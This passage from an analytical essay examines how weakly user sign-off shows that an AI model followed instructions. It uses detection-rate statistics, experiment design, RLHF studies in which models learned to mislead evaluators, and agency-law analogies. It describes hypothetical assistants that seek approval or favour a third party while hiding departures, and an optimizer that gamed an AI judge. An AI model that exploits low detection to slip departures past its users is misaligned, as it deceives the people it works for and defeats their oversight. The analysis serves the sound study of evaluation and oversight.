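If none of 60 people catches the postponement, the experimenter can say with 95% confidence only that the true detection rate is below about 5%. With a true rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent people all miss it is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The highest *p* for which this chance is at least 5% is roughly 3/*n*, found by solving (1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05. To say with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, she would need about 300 people and no detections.

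If the 60 misses come from 15 people with four planted deviations each, the limit can rise to 18%. In the worst case, each person catches either all of their deviations or none, which leaves only 15 independent observations.

A single person's record is even weaker evidence. By the same formula with *n* = 4, someone who missed all four of Wu's swaps could have had up to a 53% chance of catching each one. An employer who used four planted deviations to identify careless staff would often pick the wrong people.

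### Departures are a sample too

If 246 people all receive the email that postpones the answer to Mr Patel, the result is a good estimate of how often people notice the departure in that email. But the experimenter usually wants to learn about departures of that kind in general, and she has tested only one example.

Suppose detection rates for different departures have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which is plausible given how much rates varied between defects in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. With five departures, the average detection rate would have a standard error of about 9 points, even with a million participants. With 25 departures, the standard error would fall to 4 points. An experimenter would therefore learn more from testing 25 departures on ten people each than from testing five departures on 50 people each.

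This requires many matched pairs, but she can reuse them across participants. If she writes 20 emails in two versions each, every participant can review all 20, with one email, chosen at random for each person, in its altered version and the other 19 in their faithful versions. Each email then serves as a plant for some participants and a control for others, and its position in the session can vary too. A mixed-effects model can adjust for each email as well as each person.

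### What to settle before collecting data

The experimenter should publish a plan before recruiting anyone, a practice called preregistration. The plan should state that the main result is whether participants notice the first plant, and should specify what counts as noticing, the number of participants, the statistical model and the rules for excluding people. It should also say when recruitment ends. Otherwise, an experimenter who checks the results every day could stop recruiting when the difference between two procedures happens to look large.

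An experimenter who expects to lose 15% of participants to exclusions needs to recruit 290 to end up with 246. Becker and colleagues calculated that they needed 104 people for their first experiment and recruited 111. They then excluded nine who had raised false alarms on more than 45% of displays without a target, which left 102, two fewer than they needed.

Recruitment rules can affect the detection rate. Wu accepted only people whose previous work on the platform had an approval rate of at least 95%. These participants may read more carefully than most users, or be less willing to tell a researcher that something has gone wrong.

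Exclusion rules based on attention are the most likely to bias a study of sign-off. Researchers often drop participants who finish unusually fast, because hurried answers are usually poor data. But a user who approves the email to Mr Patel after two seconds has probably missed the postponement because she didn't read it, and excluding her miss would raise the detection rate. Participants who read an email the way they would at work should stay in the data, even if they read it carelessly. The experimenter can check attention with a separate task before the first email, apply the same rule to every group, and report the results with and without the excluded people.

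## What approval shows about intent alignment when detection is low

Suppose the treasurer asked for the email to Mr Patel to turn the offer down, and she has approved it. The association's chairman hasn't read the email, but he knows she approved it and wants to know how likely it is to do what she asked. Her approval should raise his confidence, but how much depends on how often she would have approved an email that did something else.

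### The likelihood ratio of approval

Let *D* be the share of departing outputs that users object to, and *F* the share of faithful outputs that they object to. If users sign off on everything they don't object to, the *likelihood ratio of approval* is

(1 − *F*) / (1 − *D*)

This is how many times more probable sign-off is for a faithful output than for a departing one. Bayes' rule turns it into a conclusion about the output:

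odds of a faithful output after approval = odds before approval × (1 − *F*) / (1 − *D*)

Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 emails, of which 900 follow the instruction and 100 don't. Users object to 5% of the emails that follow it and 13% of those that don't, where 13% is the detection rate from the original face experiment. They approve 855 emails that follow the instruction and 87 that don't. Of the 942 approved emails, 90.8% follow the instruction, compared with 90% of all 1,000.

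The next table keeps *F* at 5% and varies *D*. The last column is for an assistant that follows instructions only half the time.

| Detection rate *D* | Likelihood ratio | Probability that an approved output is faithful (90% before approval) | Same, if 50% before approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 90.0% | 50.0% |
| 13% | 1.09 | 90.8% | 52.2% |
| 30% | 1.36 | 92.4% | 57.6% |
| 50% | 1.90 | 94.5% | 65.5% |
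| 80% | 4.75 | 97.7% | 82.6% |
| 91% | 10.6 | 99.0% | 91.3% |

Raising detection helps most when it is already high, because the ratio depends on the share of departures that users miss. Going from 13% to 50% removes fewer than half of the misses, while going from 80% to 91% removes more than half. Eliminating false alarms wouldn't make up for low detection, because a detection rate of 13% would still give a ratio of only 1.15.

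Objections can be much more informative than approvals. In the example, users object to 45 faithful emails and 13 departing ones, so an objection raises the chance of a departure from 10% to 22%. If they objected to only 1% of the faithful emails, an objection would raise it to 59%. A developer can learn a lot from the objections of users who rarely object to faithful emails, even if their approvals are almost uninformative.

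The approval rates in the formula must account for every reason for withholding approval, not only complaints that the output departs from the instruction. In Yang's investment experiment, 88.3% of participants given the letter they had asked for sent it, compared with 75% of those given the substitute. The ratio of these rates is 1.18, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.99 to 1.40 (60 people in each group). At a ratio of 1.18, a user's approval would raise the chance that the letter is faithful from 90% to 91.4%.

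But 90% is only an assumption about how often the assistant follows instructions. In Yang's test, 64% of the letters about rehiring Alex had no unrequested changes. If users approved these letters at the same two rates, 68% of the approved letters would be faithful. For the board emails, 20% of which were faithful, the share among approved emails would be 23%. Neither figure describes an ordinary assistant, but they show that someone who relies on approval also needs to know how often the assistant departs from instructions.

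### Why repeated approvals add less than they seem to

If each approval were independent evidence, many approvals together could be strong evidence even if each one were weak. Suppose the chairman suspects that the assistant softens every refusal it writes. With a detection rate of 9% and no false alarms, one approval would multiply the odds against his suspicion by 1.1, but 50 independent approvals would multiply them by 112.

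The approvals are not independent if the same person keeps missing the same kind of departure. In *Aligning to Illusions*, 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. So four approvals in a row give a factor of at most 1/0.78, or 1.28, instead of the 1.46 expected under independence. The next table extends this with the beta-binomial model, using the same degree of clustering as in the invented split of Wu's results. Its values beyond four approvals are extrapolations.

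| Approvals by one user | Independent misses | Misses clustered as in the model | Each user catches all departures or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.29 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.10 |
| 50 | 112 | 2.1 | 1.10 |

The last column shows what happens if 91% of users never catch this kind of departure. The treasurer's first approval suggests that she is probably one of them, and her next 49 approvals add no further evidence.

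Asking several people to approve the same email helps when one reader is careless, but not when the departure is well hidden. Suppose half of all departures are like the hardest defect in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, which participants fixed 8% of the time, and half are like the easiest, which they fixed 75% of the time. If five people's misses were independent, a departure would get past all of them 7% of the time. With this mix, it would do so 33% of the time, because the hard ones would usually get through. Reviewers can also share bad habits. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators skimmed or matched keywords instead of checking analytically, and that fluent, well-structured responses led them to fill gaps and resolve contradictions themselves.

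The chairman's suspicion was also extreme. An assistant that departs from only one instruction in ten is harder to expose, because most of the outputs users approve are faithful. If users detected 13% of departures and raised no false alarms, they would approve 98.7% of its outputs. Fifty independent approvals would be only 1.9 times as likely with a perfectly faithful assistant as with this one.

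### From a faithful email to what the assistant is trying to do

So far the chairman has been asking about an email, but intent alignment concerns the assistant. To judge it from the sign-off, he must first infer that the output is faithful, then infer from faithful outputs that the assistant is trying to do what the treasurer wants.

For the first, he needs a detection rate and a false-alarm rate measured on similar work, an estimate of how often the assistant departs from instructions, and some assurance that the treasurer's instruction expressed what she wanted. Given all that, he could instead have somebody compare the email with her request, and he wouldn't need her approval.

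Low detection also makes approval rates less useful for comparing assistants. Suppose one assistant follows 98% of its instructions and another follows 50%. With *D* at 13% and *F* at 5%, users approve 94.8% of the first assistant's outputs and 91.0% of the second's. If users caught 80% of departures, the approval rates would be 93.5% and 57.5%.

A company with thousands of sign-offs could reliably measure a difference of four percentage points. It could even estimate the share of outputs that depart:

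share departing = (objection rate − *F*) / (*D* − *F*)

But when *D* and *F* are close, a small error in either causes a large error in the estimate. Users object to 5.16% of the better assistant's outputs. If the company knows that *F* is 5%, it correctly estimates that 2% of outputs depart from instructions. If it thinks that *F* is 4%, it estimates 13% from the same objection rate.

The second inference would still be hard if somebody had checked every output perfectly. An assistant that tries to do what the treasurer wants will write a clear refusal to Mr Patel. So will one that tries only to win her approval, if it expects her to notice a departure from her instructions. An assistant that favours the heating firm might also write the refusal, to avoid losing her trust before a larger decision. The refusal is about equally probable under all three motives, so it barely helps to tell them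 apart.

Behaviour could help distinguish the motives in situations where they would lead to different emails. A researcher could compare how often the assistant departs from instructions when it has reason to expect a close check and when it doesn't. An assistant that seeks approval has more to gain from departing when nobody will look, while one that only misreads requests should misread them about equally often in both cases. Twenty departures that all benefit the heating firm are also more worrying than twenty unrelated mistakes. Disclosure is another useful sign, because an assistant that is trying to do what the treasurer wants should tell her when it has knowingly done something else.

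Yang's model tests show that a record of faithful work may reveal little. Some models wrote every letter when there had been no earlier conversation but withheld letters after a long one. After each request in the main test, Yang asked the model whether there was anything else the user should hear before acting. In 268 of 270 cases, the model stated a position based on the earlier conversation. GPT-5.5 did so in all 45 of its runs, although it had written the requested letter every time. A model's willingness to write a letter therefore doesn't reveal what it would say about the decision. Writing the letter and then stating a position isn't evidence of misalignment, since a good employee can disagree with a decision and still carry it out.

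### When an AI learns from approval

Developers often use approval to train AI systems as well as to judge them. This training can change which departures from instructions remain, so a detection rate measured beforehand may overstate how often users notice them.

Suppose 50 of an assistant's 1,000 emails contain an obvious departure, which users catch 80% of the time, and another 50 contain a subtle one, which they catch 5% of the time. The average detection rate is 42.5%. The developer then trains the assistant to produce each kind of email in proportion to how many users approved it, with *F* still at 5%.

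| | Outputs that depart | Detection rate for those departures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.0% | 42.5% |
| After one round | 6.3% | 18.0% |
| After two rounds | 5.5% | 8.2% |

The training has reduced the number of departures, but nearly all of the remaining ones are subtle, so approval now raises the chance that an email is faithful only from 94.5% to 94.7%. An experimenter who still planted obvious and subtle departures in equal numbers would measure a detection rate of 42.5% and wrongly conclude that 96.6% of approved emails were faithful.

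In this example, users approve subtle departures exactly as often as faithful emails, so training doesn't make these departures more common. If users preferred a softened refusal to the plain one they had asked for, each round would make softened refusals more common. To keep up with either change, an experimenter needs to find the current assistant's own departures by comparing its outputs with the instructions, then model new planted departures on them. Users' complaints would mostly reveal the kind of departure that training is already removing.

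### The evidence from Wen and colleagues

The best-known experimental evidence for this kind of selection comes from small models that are now several generations old. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, with automatic rewards meant to imitate human judgements. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests.

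They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after training. Readers had three minutes for each answer and programmers had ten minutes for each program. Training raised approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points while barely improving correctness. People also became worse at rejecting wrong outputs:

| Task | Wrong outputs rejected before training | Wrong outputs rejected after training |
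|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward designed for this task | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions, general reward | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs | 70.4% | 52.1% |

Programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so a lack of effort doesn't explain why they did worse. The model's incorrect programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. Wen and colleagues measured whether outputs were correct, not whether they followed an instruction. Their evaluators knew that outputs could be wrong and earned more for judging them correctly, so unsuspecting users would presumably have rejected fewer outputs.

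However, it is doubtful whether ordinary training would have had this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the questions never received the story. During training, the model answering the questions received an extract so short that it lacked the necessary information in about 86% to 88% of cases. This left the model little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound persuasive.

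Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three settings, the questions with the general reward, using a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. When they trained the newer model without the full stories, as in the original training, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but the reward still didn't rise at the expense of correctness. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, whose problem descriptions were also cut short in about a third of cases.

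The human evaluations therefore still show that people found it harder to reject wrong outputs from these trained models, but they are poor evidence of how much a well-run training process would worsen the problem. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has already happened in production systems trained on user feedback. A sign-off is a form of user feedback, so their criticism is less reassuring for a company that trains on sign-offs than for one that pays annotators.

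Later work has found related problems with automated evaluators. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly revised an AI agent's instructions to improve its score from an AI judge. One mislabelled case made the agent's correct warnings about missing tax clauses look like mistakes. The program then deleted the tax rules from the instructions, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at its job. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) argues more generally that systematic errors by evaluators give models an incentive to fit those errors. It proposes including a description of the evaluator during training and replacing it with a description of an ideal evaluator when people use the model. Neither paper measures how often human users approve departures from their instructions.

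### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Training on approval can also go wrong even if it doesn't make departures harder to see, because every departure a user approves becomes a mislabelled example. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu tested how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate, using 160,800 pairs of AI responses in which people had marked the better one. Wu swapped the labels on a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters.

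Wu's main measure was the reward margin, the average difference between the scores a model gives to the preferred and the rejected response. Swapping about 16.3% of the labels halved the margin in the smaller model, and swapping about 32.6% halved it in the larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred response got the higher score, changed much less. In the smaller model it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%.

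Randomly mislabeled preferences can shrink the gap between a model's scores for two responses without changing its accuracy. For example, if 80% of people prefer response A to response B, the ideal margin in this kind of model is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If 30% of the labels are swapped at random, A wins in 62% of them, and the margin drops to ln(0.62/0.38), or 0.49. The margin shrinks by about two-thirds, but the model still scores A higher than B.

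Wu's abstract calls accuracy "virtually unchanged", which is fair when 10% of the labels were swapped but too generous at 30%, where the smaller model lost 4.5 points. Swapping half of the labels lowered that model's accuracy by 17.4 points, to the level of guessing, so the loss at 30% was about a quarter of its original lead over guessing. A developer with a record of past accuracy might notice that loss, but one with no clean model for comparison might not.

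The weaker signal matters when a system uses the scores to choose responses. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, picked the one that a reward model scored highest, and judged that choice with the model trained on unswapped labels. When half of the training labels were swapped, the choice was no better than a random one. The corrupted model's own scores still rose with the number of responses, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the choices were improving.

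These results and the 91% of swaps that people missed do not together show that most preference labels are wrong, because nobody deliberately swaps labels in ordinary annotation. If software swapped choices by accident and annotators caught 9% of the errors, it would have to swap about 18% of the choices for 16.3% of the labels to be wrong. Wu mentions one such accident, a scoring bug in the widely used dataset UltraFeedback that affected the preferred response in nearly half of all examples and went unnoticed for months.

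In the example of 1,000 emails, 9.2% of the approved ones depart from the instruction, a smaller share than it took to halve either model's margin. But the errors in approvals probably aren't random. Wu found that swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest left it mostly intact. Wu considers swapping the close pairs more realistic, because people are more likely to miss a swap when their preference is weak. That case is still extreme, because it reversed every close pair and people would get only some of them wrong.

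Wu also used small reward models and never trained an assistant with them. The larger model tolerated twice as many wrong labels, and reward models used in practice are often even larger. The original labels already contained errors, so the total share of wrong labels needed to halve the margin was higher than the share Wu swapped.

### Whether people would catch more with something at stake

Defenders of sign-off can point out that participants in these experiments had no investment or boiler of their own at risk. The radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues believed the mammograms came from real patients, and they caught 70% of the planted cancers. With a 5% false alarm rate, that detection rate would give approval a likelihood ratio of 3.2, raising the chance that an output matches the user's intent from 90% to 96.6%.

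Radiologists, however, are trained and employed to search for one kind of problem, whereas the treasurer wants to finish an email. A chance of winning €50 made no detectable difference to how many swaps people reported in the Tübingen photograph experiment, though €50 is a small incentive compared with avoiding a bad contract.

Expertise doesn't guarantee a high ratio either. *EduPanel* (2026) asked experts how far they agreed with the outputs of an AI system that grades teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. The experts agreed less with an erroneous output than with a correct one 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If their judgements follow the two bell curves of signal detection theory, this corresponds to a *d′* of about 1.0. Experts who objected to only 5% of correct outputs would then catch about 27% of the errors, giving a ratio of 1.3. Objecting more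 readily would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

The objection about stakes is a good reason not to use 13% as the detection rate for important work, but it doesn't justify assuming a rate of 91%. Detection would have to be that high for a user's approval to raise the chance of intent alignment from 90% to 99%.

### Approving a departure knowingly

If the treasurer notices the postponement and prefers it, her approval is good evidence of what she now wants. Counting this case as a missed departure would make approval look less reliable than it is.

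The effect on the ratio could be large. Suppose all 34 people who sent Yang's suspension letter and later said they wanted suspension had read the letter and agreed to the change before sending it. Then 11 of the 26 participants who hadn't accepted the change sent the letter anyway, and approval would be 2.1 times as likely for the requested letter as for an unwanted one, instead of 1.18 times. This is the most generous assumption, since some of the 34 probably changed their minds after sending the letter.

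Courts have faced a similar problem with human agents. In agency law, *ratification* is a principal's decision to accept an act that her agent had no authority to perform. The act then binds her as if she had authorised it. Section 4.06 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, covers what the principal must know. DeMott, who was responsible for drafting the Restatement as its Reporter, explains in *Ratification* that the principal's consent counts only if she knows all the material facts and consents to the specific act.

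One of DeMott's examples is a Colorado case, *Siener v. Zeff*. A lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and disappeared with the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that protects clients of dishonest lawyers, and the insurer argued that taking this money ratified the settlement. The court refused to treat it as clear ratification without further investigation. Nothing the client had signed indicated that taking the fund's money would mean accepting the settlement. The treasurer's click on "send" may be similarly ambiguous if the screen doesn't show that she is accepting a postponement.

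The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification* requires a conscious decision made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". But ignorance doesn't always protect a principal. According to Justia's summary of *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services* (2018), a marketing company had not ratified its agent's unlawful text messages because it neither knew of them nor knew facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. According to the law firm Proskauer, the court in *Henderson* thought that a company using debt collectors had enough information to call for investigation and could have ratified their conduct through wilful ignorance.

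These rules concern people and companies, so they apply to an AI assistant only by analogy. Even so, a court might reasonably think the treasurer knew what she was approving, because the whole email was on her screen. She could also be bound without having really consented. Under estoppel, which DeMott also discusses, a principal who appears to have ratified an act may be unable to deny having done so once someone has reasonably relied on that appearance to their detriment. If Mr Patel turns down other work while he waits, it may be fair for the association to bear the loss. But holding the association responsible would not be evidence that the treasurer wanted to postpone the answer or that the assistant was trying to do what she wanted.

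Under section 8.06 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a principal's consent can excuse conduct that would otherwise breach the agent's duty of loyalty, but the agent must generally disclose every material fact that it knows or should know would affect her judgement. Departing from an instruction is a different breach, but the same standard would suit AI assistants. Yang likewise recommends that assistants disclose important departures outside the document and ask for explicit approval. If the assistant had written "I've postponed the decision instead of refusing. Is that all right?", a "yes" would be much better evidence of consent than an unexplained click.

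### Later consequences and other checks

Many missed departures come to light eventually. Mr Patel might ring to ask when he can expect an answer. If 80% of the departures that users miss would cause a complaint within a month, a quiet month is strong evidence. With *D* at 13% and *F* at 5%, approval followed by a month without complaints has a ratio of

0.95 / (0.87 × 0.20) = 5.5

which raises a 90% chance of a faithful email to 98%. Most of that comes from the quiet month, since approval alone contributes only 1.09.

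Relying on consequences works best when mistakes do little harm and someone finds out quickly. It fails when the email has already committed the association to a contract, or when the departure benefits the only person who knows about it. The treasurer also has to realize that the assistant caused the consequence. People who accept a false outcome often remember it as their own choice, so when Mr Patel rings she may believe she asked for the postponement.

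Other checks can help sooner. The AI model that triggered the barking dog in the AI Watchdog experiment caught 87% of manipulative turns and wrongly flagged 25% of neutral ones. A checker with the same rates for departures would raise no alert 5.8 times as often when an output followed the instructions as when it departed from them. That ratio is far higher than the one for user approval at a detection rate of 13%. A second check adds the most when it catches what the first one misses, so a machine that compares two texts may be more useful than a second reader who is also tired.

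An automated checker needs access to the relevant evidence, though. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that AI judges miss defects when they don't have access to the evidence for them. A system that acts on a judge's reports automatically can also introduce new defects. The treasurer's software can give a checker her request, but it can't include wishes she never wrote down.

Users can also provide information that a checker lacks. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), two AI models revised flawed texts with or without feedback from users. The revisions made without feedback fixed fewer of the planted flaws, but an AI judge consistently preferred them when they came from the larger model. So a developer who replaced users' objections with an AI judge's preferences could lose some of the best evidence of what users want.

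### Whether intentions are easier to check than values

Herd's case for instruction-following and the proposal by Leike and colleagues both depend on the assumption that people can tell whether a system has done what they intended. Low detection rates weaken that assumption, but they don't show that checking whether a system has good values would be just as easy.

Researchers can measure and improve the detection rate for departures from instructions because the recorded instruction gives them something definite to compare with the output. No such text exists for the values of humanity, and people would disagree about what it should contain. Approval would be no safer as a test of values than as a test of whether an output followed instructions. In the clipboard survey, people accepted most reversals of their own moral and political opinions.

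However, a person who follows Herd's plan has to keep checking for as long as she uses the system. At a detection rate of 13%, she will miss most departures from her instructions, and she will usually feel that she has checked. The treasurer's instruction also covers only part of what she wants. As an assistant takes on longer tasks with less detailed requests, more depends on wishes she hasn't stated. Judging those wishes requires some of the knowledge of her values that instruction-following was supposed to make unnecessary.

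Herd suggests that the system should confirm its understanding before acting, which may solve part of the problem. The treasurer would probably notice a mistake more easily in "I'll tell Mr Patel that you'll answer later" than in the middle of a polite email. But she still has to read the confirmation, and an assistant can confirm one thing and write another. An experimenter could measure how often users notice each kind of departure by planting one in the confirmation for some users and only in the email for others.

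Intentions are arguably easier to check than values when someone has recorded the instruction and compares the output with it, using a method with a known detection rate. Ordinary user approval doesn't meet these conditions. Even a perfect comparison would show only that the assistant followed the instruction, and the developer would still need other evidence about what it was trying to do.
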